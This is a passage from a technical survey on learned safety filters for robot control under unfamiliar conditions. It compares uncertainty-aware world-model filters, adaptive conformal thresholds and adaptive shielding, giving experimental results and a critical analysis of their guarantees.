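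UNISafe learns its safety value function from this margin using the same equation as the ordinary filter, so the penalty spreads backwards to earlier states. If every available action leads within a few steps to a transition above the threshold, the current state has a negative value even if it is familiar. The filter can therefore intervene while it can still keep the system in familiar states, which Haider and colleagues' detectors could not do.

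The Lyapunov density models from an earlier section plan ahead in a similar way, but they rely on familiar states being safe. UNISafe doesn't rely on this, because recorded failures have a negative margin even when they are familiar.

When deployed, the robot carries out the task policy's action if that action's uncertainty is below the threshold and the predicted next state has a high enough value. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts. Seo and colleagues also propose stopping the robot if the fallback policy's action is too uncertain. In a demonstration with a robot arm, changing one block's colour did not trigger a stop, but larger changes to the scene did.

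### How much it helps the car

To test the detector, Seo and colleagues trained a world model on 1,000 safe drives and declared everything beyond the area they covered a failure. The filter had no examples of failure at all, so it had to rely on uncertainty alone. They compared its decisions with the exact answer, using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of safe states it accepts and the share of unsafe states it rejects:

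| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe states accepted | Safe runs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.94 | 5% | 97% |
| Variance of the predicted means | 0.93 | 3% | 94% |
| Density of code and action | 0.93 | 12% | 77% |
| Largest predicted randomness | 0.83 | 12% | 79% |
| Density of the code alone | 0.78 | 44% | 64% |

The density of the code alone performed worst, as expected from the jumping car. Plain variance did nearly as well as the divergence, probably because this car's movements contain little randomness.

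The threshold matters more than the choice between those two, and setting it too high is far more harmful than setting it too low by the same amount. When Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3, balanced accuracy fell to 0.71 and the filter accepted 56% of unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3, balanced accuracy fell only to 0.91, and the filter rejected 15% of safe states instead of 7%.

For a second test, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The data contained 1,000 expert drives that never came dangerously close, plus a varying number of random ones, some of which did:

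| Random drives added | Balanced accuracy, LatentSafe | Balanced accuracy, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The ordinary filter was no better than guessing with no random drives, and using uncertainty did not improve it once there were 500 or more. One would expect this if UNISafe helps only by compensating for missing data. The result is also a reason to collect the missing data where that is cheap and harmless.

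With 50 random drives, UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of 181 difficult starts, where the car was heading for the obstacle, and the ordinary filter did so in 63%. Across all starts the two were about equal (97% and 98%), because most starts were easy.

### Pulling out the middle block

The harder simulated task was for a robot arm to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings of the task policy, both safe and unsafe. Seo and colleagues then ran the same policy with different filters from 1,000 random starts:

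| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Conservative loss on recorded data | 33% | 63% | 4% | 2% |
| Conservative loss on predicted data | 41% | 47% | 12% | 55% |
| LatentSafe | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 28% | 71% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe, largest predicted randomness | 25% | 64% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe, density | 24% | 66% | 10% | 28% |
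| UNISafe, divergence | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, variance of the means | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe with the divergence had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe. Fewer than half of the prevented failures became successes, and the rest became unfinished runs. UNISafe also replaced about five times as many actions as LatentSafe.

Seo and colleagues describe this version as having the lowest failure rate, but the version with plain variance failed two percentage points less often. With 1,000 runs each, that gap could be chance. However, the plain-variance version left 28% of its runs unfinished, against 8% for this version, and that difference is too large to be chance. Contact between blocks is much less predictable than the car's movements, and plain variance evidently counted some of that randomness as unfamiliarity. Plain variance might still be the better choice if a failure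 were very serious and an unfinished run harmless.

Both conservative losses did worse than the ordinary filter, and the one on predicted data replaced more than half of the actions without preventing any failures overall. Seo and colleagues explain that such losses shift the values up or down, so zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. They had to choose a new boundary from calibration data. However, the conservative barrier function of Tabbara and Sibai did better than an ordinary one in their own tests, perhaps because its loss explicitly keeps the values of states labelled safe above zero.

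An ordinary filter can make a policy more dangerous. A task policy trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations failed in 44% of runs without a filter and 51% with LatentSafe. A likely reason is that the fallback policy took unfamiliar actions that the world model wrongly predicted to be safe. With UNISafe, 15% of runs failed, but 28% were unfinished. When Seo and colleagues also varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks, the original policy failed in 52% of runs without a filter, 49% with LatentSafe and 22% with UNISafe.

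The UNISafe paper also tested using the uncertainty score as a penalty on the task policy's reward instead of treating high uncertainty as a failure. The resulting policy failed in 63% of runs, and adding UNISafe reduced this to 26%. With a penalty, a policy can accept some uncertainty if the reward is high enough, whereas a filter's limit applies regardless of reward.

### The Jenga tower

In a hardware experiment, a robot arm had to take a block out of a Jenga tower and put it on top. The tower can collapse in far more ways than anyone could record. The world model learned from 720 recordings, including 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that touched nothing.

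Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had each made the tower collapse, letting a filter replace actions along the way. The tower collapsed in 41 of the 50 replays with LatentSafe and in 4 with UNISafe. UNISafe replaced 19% of the actions and LatentSafe 8%, even though LatentSafe had the stricter limit on predicted safety. LatentSafe overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions by too much for the stricter limit to compensate.

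This difference is much larger than in the simulation, and it shows that the method can stop real collapses. But the recorded movements don't adjust when the filter replaces an action. The remaining movements may no longer fit the arm's position, so the test can't show how often the robot would still have completed the task. A person controlling the arm with UNISafe could tilt and pull blocks out normally, but Seo and colleagues report no success rates for this. The blocks in the tower were also arranged the same way throughout.

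### What the calibration promises

For the Jenga tower, the threshold guarantees at least a 90% chance that no more than 10% of the steps in a new run exceed it, provided the run is similar to the calibration runs. Up to one run in ten may have more, so in the worst case an average of 19% of the steps in familiar runs would exceed the threshold.

Even that figure is an average over all the sets of 30 runs that Seo and colleagues might have collected. Some sets give a lower threshold by chance, and about 4% of sets would give one so low that more than 20% of familiar runs, rather than the intended 10%, would break the 10% limit.

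The guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar data, not how many new hazards the detector will catch. A detector that gave every run a random score would also satisfy it, but would catch new hazards only by luck. With the car's detector, raising the threshold by 0.3 could only reduce false alarms, so the guarantee still held, but the share of unsafe states the filter accepted rose from 5% to 56%.

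Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false. Suppose one step in 1,000 is truly new, the detector catches every new step, and 5% of familiar steps also exceed the threshold. Then only about 2% of the alarms are genuine. This weakens Seo and colleagues' argument that a transition above the threshold can reliably count as out-of-distribution because such scores are rare in familiar data.

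Measuring how many new inputs a detector catches requires examples of them. For the robot planner with the impossible steps, developers could generate 100,000 invalid cases for each skill and check that the threshold separated them from the training data. This works for impossible commands such as picking up a table, because many are easy to write down, but it wouldn't work for a tower that falls in a way nobody has thought of.

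A prediction with a low score can also be wrong. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can be wrong about familiar transitions, and that UNISafe averages over random outcomes, so it may accept an action that usually works but occasionally fails. Seo and Bajcsy addressed the problem with random outcomes a year later, using the adversary described in the previous section.

Like the latent filters in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, the detector can't distinguish situations that the encoder maps to the same code. If a Jenga block is much heavier than the recorded ones but looks the same, its code may be the same too, and then the extra weight can't increase the ensemble's disagreement until the arm touches the block. After that, the tower moves differently than predicted. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses such prediction errors to make a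 latent filter more cautious while the robot is running.

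## Correcting the safety estimate from errors seen during use

After each action, a robot can compare its world model's prediction with what its cameras show. This can reveal mistakes that ensemble disagreement misses, because networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

### Agreement on a wrong prediction

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether ensemble disagreement rises as a latent world model's errors build up over many predicted steps. They trained the same recurrent type of world model that UNISafe uses on four simulated tasks, one in which a cart swings up a pole and three in which a robot runs or hops. An ensemble of five small networks learned to predict the next latent code. Each world model then predicted 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. They carried out the same actions in the simulator and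 compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's.

The prediction error grew with every step, whatever the starting state. Disagreement stayed low throughout for familiar starting states. For unfamiliar ones, it began high but soon fell to the same low level, even though the error kept growing. When the model received a new observation at every step, the error from unfamiliar states shrank instead.

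Plots of the codes suggest an explanation. The model seems to pull its predictions towards regions with so much training data that the ensemble's members agree. The predicted car that jumped out of the rectangle in the previous section may be an extreme case. For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined an ensemble that predicts joint angles and speeds directly. From an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so the problem was visible.

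They call the pull an observation rather than a definitive finding. They chose the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement, so some decline in disagreement was likely even without a pull. But this selection can't explain why the error grew from familiar states while disagreement stayed low.

This second pattern is more worrying for UNISafe, because a path that starts in a familiar state and slowly goes wrong may never cross its threshold. UNISafe would reject a path that starts with high disagreement, even if the disagreement then falls. The predictions also overestimated rewards, probably because the data best covered the regions where the policy performed well. A safety value function trained on such predictions could also overestimate safety, although Berger and colleagues tested only rewards.

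Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that a world model's errors concentrate where data is sparse, so signals from the model itself can predict them. They tested three such signals on a 350-million-parameter model trained on 200 simulated tasks. One signal is how much the predicted code varies when the model starts from different random noise. On about 9,000 held-out 24-frame sequences, all three signals rose with the actual prediction error.

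The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Hansen and Wang's sequences came from tasks that their model had trained on, the model has a different design, and a signal that tracks the error over thousands of sequences can still miss it in a particular one. Berger and colleagues also accept that disagreement is informative about a single step, and their objection concerns long predictions.

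Hansen and Wang describe another error that occurs before the model makes any predictions. If a maze was not in the training data, the model may reconstruct the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data, so every later prediction starts from the wrong maze.

### When two situations share a code

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measured the problem from the first section, that a latent filter must treat a safe state and an unsafe state alike if they share a code. A better critic does not help, because the code no longer contains the information that distinguishes the two states.

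In their test, a planner pushed a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random place. The camera image showed the block, but the ball's measured position and speed did not. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. A filter that used the world model's own code made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, rejecting the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116.

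This problem did not show up in the overall error rate. Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of all dangerous actions. The filter on the world model's code accepted 1.8% of them, but it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. It also refused 30% of safe actions. A filter with a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, accepted 2.9% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block and refused 16% of safe actions. It made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of the pairs. The filter on the world model's code did so for 0% of the pairs, and adding the safety labels to the world model's training raised this only to 10%.

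They also measured what share of safe actions a filter must refuse, given the code it uses, in order to reject every recorded hazard. They grouped similar codes and actions into cells and assumed that a filter makes one decision per cell. Such a filter must refuse every action in a cell that contains a hazard, so the share of safe actions in those cells is the minimum it must refuse. This share was 96% to 97% for the world model's code and 44% to 46% for the separate encoder's. Real filters can draw finer distinctions within a cell, so they refuse fewer safe actions, but the ranking was the same.

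The difference also appeared in the planner's results. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, and 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. The filter on the world model's code reduced collisions to 4%, but the planner then reached only 39% of the goals. With the separate encoder, collisions fell to 7% and the planner still reached 72% of the goals.

A missing block is also hard to detect from prediction errors. The world model can predict the code well while the ball rolls freely, and the error appears only when the ball bounces off the block that the code does not contain.

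### A threshold that moves with the errors

The conformal thresholds in the previous section were fixed before the robot started, but adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold after every step. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method for data whose distribution changes over time, such as stock prices.

At each step the method sets a threshold for the next prediction error and then observes the error. A miss is an error above the threshold. Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses the user will tolerate and $\alpha_t$ the current level, which starts at $\alpha$. The threshold is the value that a share $\alpha_t$ of the past errors exceed. After each step,

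$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the step size. Take $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, which are the settings in most of the robot tests below. From a level of 0.2, a miss lowers the level to 0.16 and so raises the threshold. A hit raises the level to 0.21 and lowers the threshold a little. One miss cancels four hits, so the level holds steady when one step in five is a miss.

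Gibbs and Candès proved that the share of misses approaches the target whatever the data look like. The argument is short. If the level falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite, the next step cannot be a miss, and the level rises again. If it goes above 1, every step is a miss and the level falls. It therefore always stays between $-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$. The level's total change over $T$ steps is $\lambda$ times the sum of all the differences $\alpha-\text{err}_t$, so that sum is limited too. Dividing by $T\lambda$ gives

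$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}=\frac{0.8+0.05}{0.05\,T}=\frac{17}{T}$$

After 100 steps the share of misses is within 0.17 of the target, and after 1,000 steps within 0.017. The 17 in this bound comes from the possibility of too few misses. The bound is tighter for too many misses, which is the case that matters for safety. Too many misses push the level down, and it can fall only from 0.2 to −0.05. By the same argument, the share of misses exceeds the target by at most $0.25/(0.05\,T)=5/T$, which allows at most 25 misses in 100 steps.

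Because the method assumes nothing about the data, its guarantee covers only an average. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the ordinary conformal guarantee for this reason. The 25 misses could all fall in the few seconds when the robot is next to an obstacle. A larger step size makes the threshold respond faster, but also makes it swing between too strict and too lax. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005, a tenth of the one above, to predict how much share prices would fluctuate. Their method stayed close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a version with a fixed level failed badly on shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae. But they had years of daily prices to average over, and a robot may have only a few seconds.

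### Checking the critic against its next estimate

This method requires an error that the safety filter can measure during use. Because the true safety value is never available, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, measure the error against the critic's own training target. After the robot acts and observes the next state, their method, ACoFi (adaptive conformal filtering), computes the target that the critic would have learned from in training and subtracts it from the score that the critic gave the action.

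If the critic gave a margin of 3.0 and the target is 2.2, the gap is 0.8. If the target is higher than the score, the gap counts as zero, since the critic was then too cautious and not too bold. Adaptive conformal inference turns the past gaps into a safety allowance $q$, and the task policy's next action must score at least

$$q+\gamma\epsilon+(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small required margin and $\ell(s)$ the present distance to failure. With $\gamma=0.98$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\ell(s)=5$, the required score is about 0.2 when $q=0$ and about 1.0 when $q=0.8$. An action with a score of 0.7 would pass at first, but the fallback policy would replace it once the gaps had grown.

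Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with a filter that had a fixed threshold. In one test, a simulated car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles, and random disturbances changed its speed or steering. The numbers are averages over 16 runs of roughly 600 steps:

| Conditions | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Fallback steps, fixed threshold | Fallback steps, ACoFi |
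|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

In a harder task, a car had to navigate among fixed and movable obstacles for 1,000 steps using only camera images. ACoFi reduced unsafe steps from 140 to 36, and the car reached about as many goals as with the fixed threshold (1.20 against 1.16). With the target lowered to 0.1, unsafe steps fell to 20 and goals to 0.80. The task policy reached 5.92 goals without a filter, so either filter made the car safer but cut the number of goals it reached by more than three-quarters.

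In these results, Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the *learned* value was too low, and did not count collisions with the obstacles. If the value function rates a dangerous place as safe, driving through it is not counted as unsafe. The results show that ACoFi keeps the learned value high, which is only indirect evidence that it keeps the car safe. The guarantee has the same weakness, because it also concerns the learned value.

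The gap can also be misleading. Suppose the critic rates a state and the next one at 3 when the true value of both is −1. Each is wrong by 4, but the two estimates match, so the gap is close to zero and the threshold does not move.

### Comparing predicted and observed codes

Cao and Bansal, in *When World Models Lie*, take their error from the camera. The world model predicts the next code, the encoder computes the actual code from the next image, and the distance between the two is the error. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent errors into a radius $r$. Before each action, the filter searches all codes within that radius of the predicted next code $\hat z$ for the lowest safety value:

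$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le r}V(z)$$

Suppose the code is a single number, the safety value is that number minus 2, and the predicted code is 3. The ordinary filter uses the safety value at the predicted code, which is 1. The lowest safety value within a radius of 0.5 around the predicted code is 0.5, and within a radius of 0.9 it is 0.1. A filter that requires this lowest value to exceed 0.15 accepts the action at the smaller radius and switches to the fallback policy at the larger one.

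A very large radius would include codes that match no physical situation, and the filter would reject everything. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius, using the errors from a set of calibration runs. Each run starts at the cap because it has no observed errors yet, and the radius shrinks if the predictions are accurate.

The cap weakens the guarantee because the filter can no longer use an unlimited radius after a series of misses. With the settings for the real robot, in at least 75% of runs like the calibration runs, the error is guaranteed to exceed the radius in at most a fraction $0.2+0.25+17/T$ of the $T$ steps. For 100 steps this bound is 62%, so support for the method has to come from its tests.

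The clearest of these is a simulated car that drives onto a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in any of the 1,500 training runs. With UNISafe, the car hit the obstacle. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the patch than outside, because all its networks had learned the normal speed and nothing in the code or the action indicated that the speed had changed. This is a case of the changed dynamics described in the first section.

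The car using ACoFi also crashed. ACoFi's gap stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch, because the target was at least as high as the critic's score, so the threshold did not rise. The distance between predicted and observed codes jumped immediately, and the new filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal present this as a case study, so it shows how the other two signals can fail but not how often.

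### A vase and a tomato

In a larger comparison, Cao and Bansal used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a globe and put it on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings, 1,286 of them failures. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. The ordinary latent filter often stepped in only after the vase had tipped too far.

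They then disturbed the world model. In some runs it predicted in steps of 0.05 or 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, and in others it received camera images up to four steps old. UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the methods under these disturbances, but it left many runs unfinished because its disagreement score kept crossing the threshold, so the fallback policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the ordinary latent filter, but it also left more runs unfinished than it did without the disturbances.

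Cao and Bansal defend their unfinished runs by arguing that an arm that has stopped can try again but can't undo breaking a vase. The argument is fair, and it supports UNISafe even more strongly.

The disturbances also suit a method based on prediction errors. A model with the wrong time step makes a visible error at nearly every step, long before the arm gets near the vase. An unusually top-heavy vase would have been a harder test, for the same reason as the heavy Jenga block in the previous section.

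Cao and Bansal tested the filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 recorded movements that had originally succeeded and 20 that had failed, and let each filter intervene. Testing four filters in three conditions took 480 runs. In ordinary conditions, all four prevented many of the failures. When the recorded movement jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and the ordinary filter prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many because the ensemble identified the jerk as an unfamiliar action.

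The methods differed most when the camera images were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old. The best older method rescued half as many throws as the new filter. Old images still look familiar, which is probably why UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold. However, as in the Jenga test, the replayed movements did not react to interventions, so UNISafe could not stall as it did in the simulation.

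Because it searches for the worst code, the new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step on a fast graphics card, while the others took 17 or 18. The robot acts 15 times a second, which leaves 67 milliseconds for each step.

### Inferring what has changed

A small one-step error can have large consequences. The car from the earlier examples travels at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. On ice that halves the effect of its brakes, it needs 20 metres. After a tenth of a second of full braking, it slows to 9.75 metres per second instead of 9.5, an error of 0.25. If the filter uses this error as its radius, with positions in metres and speeds in metres per second, the worst safety value within that radius is only about half a metre lower than the ordinary one. The filter would brake about half a metre earlier, when it should brake 10 metres earlier, because it allows for only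 one step of error and the value function is still based on dry-road braking for the rest of the way.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, try to work out what has changed. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The functions $g_i$ are neural networks trained on 1,000 recorded episodes with different friction, mass and so on, and then kept fixed. During use, the method fits only the weights $b_i$ to the latest transitions, which is a small least-squares problem. In the simplest case, a single function represents the effect of the brakes. If the car slows half as much as expected, the function's weight drops from 1 to 0.5, which halves the predicted effect of the brakes in all other situations too.

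The filter, called a shield, then samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each leads. It scores each action by taking the predicted distance to the nearest hazard and subtracting an allowance based on recent prediction errors, set by adaptive conformal inference. If the predicted distance is 0.5 and the allowance is 0.2, the action scores 0.3 and passes. If the errors grow and the allowance rises to 0.6, the action scores −0.1 and fails. The shield picks one of the highest-scoring actions that pass, or the highest-scoring action if none pass. To save time, it skips this check when the robot is far from any hazard.

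Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on two simulated robots with four tasks each. In training, gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used values between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and more obstacles. The shield, combined with a change to the policy's training that discourages risky actions, balanced reward and safety better than six earlier methods, even though those methods received the true values of the hidden parameters and the shield had to infer the dynamics. The full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, and an episode took 5% to 45% longer to compute.

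They also derived a bound on the long-run violation rate. If a safe action is always available, the bound equals the tolerated rate of prediction failures, which was 2% in the experiments. If the shield finds no safe action on a tenth of the steps, the bound rises to $0.02+0.1\times0.98\approx12\%$.

The approach works only for changes that the fixed functions can express. If all the recorded robots rolled straight ahead, no set of weights will predict a sideways skid. The shield also checks only one or two steps ahead, because longer predictions accumulate errors. A car that correctly infers the effect of the ice but checks only a fifth of a second ahead will still brake far too late. A value function that depends on the inferred weights might solve this, but Kwon and colleagues did not try one.

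### Waiting for the error

Adaptive conformal inference also responds with a delay. Suppose Cao and Bansal's filter has recorded 50 errors of about 0.2, its level is 0.2, and the errors suddenly jump to 2. After one miss, the level is 0.16, and the radius is the value that 16% of the 51 recorded errors exceed, which is still about 0.2. The radius jumps to 2 only after the fourth miss, when the level (0.04) falls below the share of large errors on record (4 of 54, or 7%). If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 4 metres in those four steps.

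The delay is shorter early in a run because, with only ten errors on record, one or two misses are enough to make the filter react. In the slippery-road test, the car reached the patch at step 10, so the filter had little history to outweigh the new errors. After a long, uneventful drive, the filter would probably have reacted more slowly.

A fixed margin has no such delay, and it can work just as well if the rough size of the errors is known in advance. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive margins in simulated cruise control, where a car must keep its distance from the one ahead. The filters predicted the next step from physical formulas and had access to the exact state, so the test involved no learned safety critic. Of 180 runs, 162 were safe with a fixed margin tuned on separate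 runs, 157 with adaptive conformal inference, and 158 with the paper's own adaptive method. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The main comparison used 2,400 runs per filter, in which the car was sometimes heavier than normal, on a slope, or heavier and on a slope with weaker brakes and motor. The adaptive method was safe in 94% of runs, compared with 89% for a fixed margin based on errors in normal conditions and 95% for a larger fixed margin. A barrier function filter that assumed normal conditions was safe in 74% of runs. The same type of filter reached 99% when it required each action to be safe under eight combinations of mass, slope and motor strength, which included all the conditions in the test. Preparing for a known list of changes therefore worked better than correcting for them afterwards, but it gives no protection against changes missing from the list.

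Some changes produce no prediction error until it is too late to avoid a collision. A car that rolls onto ice at a steady speed moves just as it would on a dry road, so the world model's predictions remain accurate. The error appears only when the filter first brakes, 10 metres from the obstacle. Even if the filter reacted perfectly from that moment, the car would hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. A brief test of the brakes further back would have exposed the problem, but none of these methods takes an action in order to learn from it. Cao and Bansal describe their own filter as reactive for this reason. When the first error is the collision, as with the block that was missing from the world model's code, these methods cannot correct the safety estimate in time to prevent it.

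## What can be guaranteed about a critic's errors

If engineers knew in advance how wrong a critic could be, they could set the filter's limit to allow for the error. Training data alone can't bound the error on unfamiliar inputs, because a critic that is right about those inputs and one that is badly wrong can fit the data equally well. Every guarantee therefore depends on a further assumption, and most guarantees cover an average or a share of cases rather than every state.

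### How far the policy strays from the data

One assumption limits how much more often the new policy meets any situation than the data does. Let $e(s,a)$ be the size of the critic's error, $d_D(s,a)$ the share of the data with that state and action, and $d_\pi(s,a)$ the share of the new policy's steps. If $d_\pi/d_D$ is never larger than $C$, then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]&=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a)\\&=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}\,d_D(s,a)\,e(s,a)\\&\le C\sum_{s,a}d_D(s,a)\,e(s,a)=C\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[e]\end{aligned}$$

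If a critic's average error is 1% on the data and the coverage ratio $C$ is 20, its average error under the new policy can be as high as 20%. For example, suppose the critic is exactly right on 99% of the data but outputs 0 on the other 1%, where the actions always fail. If the new policy spends 20% of its steps there, the critic's average error is 20%.

If the policy takes an action that never appears in the data, such as gentle braking at 12 metres in the earlier example, the ratio is infinite and so is the bound. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learning from a fixed dataset can't improve on the existing policy in this case without further assumptions.

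The 1% is also hard to measure, because training measures the critic's distance from its bootstrapped targets, which contain its own estimates. In the braking example, the critic fitted its target for coasting perfectly and was still wrong by 0.476. Converting the distance from the target into the true error can multiply it by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$.

Recent results for constrained policies build on the same ratio. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, train a policy on recorded data to minimise cost and then to maximise reward. They bound the amount by which the cost-minimising policy can exceed its limit by a constant times

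$$\frac{c_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\big(pL\ln p+\ln(1/\varrho)\big)}{n}}$$

where $c_m$ is the highest cost of a single step, $p$ the number of parameters in the network, $L$ its number of layers, $n$ the number of recorded steps and $\varrho$ the probability that the bound fails. The square root of $C$ appears because training minimises squared errors.

With $c_m=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $C=20$, 10,000 parameters, three layers and two million recorded steps, the expression is about 16,600. The total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useless at these settings unless the unstated constant is tiny. Reducing the expression to 1 would take about 550 trillion recorded steps.

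One step in the proof also looks wrong. It treats the average error on the data as a limit on the error in every state, which the coverage assumption doesn't justify. Suppose one state makes up one in 10,000 steps both in the data and under the new policy, and the critic is wrong by 1 there and right everywhere else. The coverage ratio is 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.01, so the proof would limit the largest error to 0.01, when it is actually 1. The result for total cost can probably be repaired, since it needs only averages over the policy's steps, but the argument doesn't limit the error in any particular state.

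Yang and colleagues assume coverage of every policy they consider. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) assumes coverage of only one optimal policy. The usual Lagrangian methods need more coverage, because they adjust the multiplier using the estimated costs of every policy they pass through, and the data may not support those estimates. Ko and colleagues instead optimise how often the policy should visit each situation. Their bound on the shortfall from the safety limit is proportional to $C$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded steps, so four times as much data halves it.

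The guarantee assumes that an upper bound on $C$ is known and that the critic's network can represent the value of every policy exactly. In all eight simulated tasks, the method kept the average cost within its limit. The cost averaged 0.30 times the limit, but the method earned a reward of only 0.30, while imitating the safe recordings earned 0.52 at a cost of 0.82 times the limit. Like the failure bound for conservative critics, the guarantee concerns an average over the policy's behaviour, so a policy can satisfy it and still fail every time it meets some rare situation.

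### How fast the danger can change

The coverage ratio does not account for similarity between actions. If a policy always sends a motor exactly 0.5 volts, and the recorded voltages are spread continuously around 0.5, the ratio is infinite even though the recordings come arbitrarily close to 0.5. A smoothness assumption makes it possible to use these nearby recordings.

The simplest version is a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much a quantity can change per unit of change in the input. The car from the earlier examples slows by 5 metres per second every second. If it starts braking at 10 metres per second, 15 metres from an obstacle, it stops with 5 metres to spare. If engineers know that each extra metre per second adds at most 3 metres to the stopping distance, which is true of this car up to 15 metres per second, they can conclude that it will also stop in time from any speed up to $10+5/3\approx11.7$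 metres per second, even though nobody has tested it above 10. A test at 11.6 would leave 1.5 metres to spare and extend the known safe range to 12.1, close to the true limit of about 12.2.

The result depends entirely on the assumed value of 3 metres per metre per second. If the engineers had assumed 1 instead, they would have declared the car safe at 15 metres per second, where it needs 22.5 metres to stop.

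The same reasoning limits a critic's error directly. If the true risk and the critic's estimate each change by at most 0.5 per unit change in the action, an error of 0.02 at a recorded action can grow to at most $0.02+(0.5+0.5)\times0.1=0.12$ at an action 0.1 away. This bound requires the true risk to be smooth as well as the network, because a critic that outputs zero everywhere is perfectly smooth but can still have a large error where the true risk jumps.

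A Gaussian process replaces the hard limit with a probability. It is a statistical model that predicts an average and a standard deviation for every input, with a small deviation near the data and a large one far away. Suppose the typical size of the safety margin is 1, the average before any data is 0, and a measurement without noise gives a margin of 2. In one common version, the prediction half a length unit away is 1.76 with a standard deviation of 0.47. Two standard deviations below the average is 0.82, so the point counts as safe. One unit away, the average is 1.21 and the deviation 0.80, so the lower end is −0.38 and the point does not count as safe. The boundary is at about 0.83 units. (The length unit is part of the assumption, and it sets how quickly neighbouring points stop resembling each other.)

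Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause used this kind of model in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). Their robot starts in a few states known to be safe and adds a new one only if the low end of its predicted safety range is above the threshold. The robot must also be able to reach the new state and return from it through states already judged safe, because a rover could be safe at the bottom of a crater but unable to climb out. They tested the method on a simulated rover, using elevation data from Mars. The effects of the rover's movements were known in advance, and only the safety of the terrain was uncertain.

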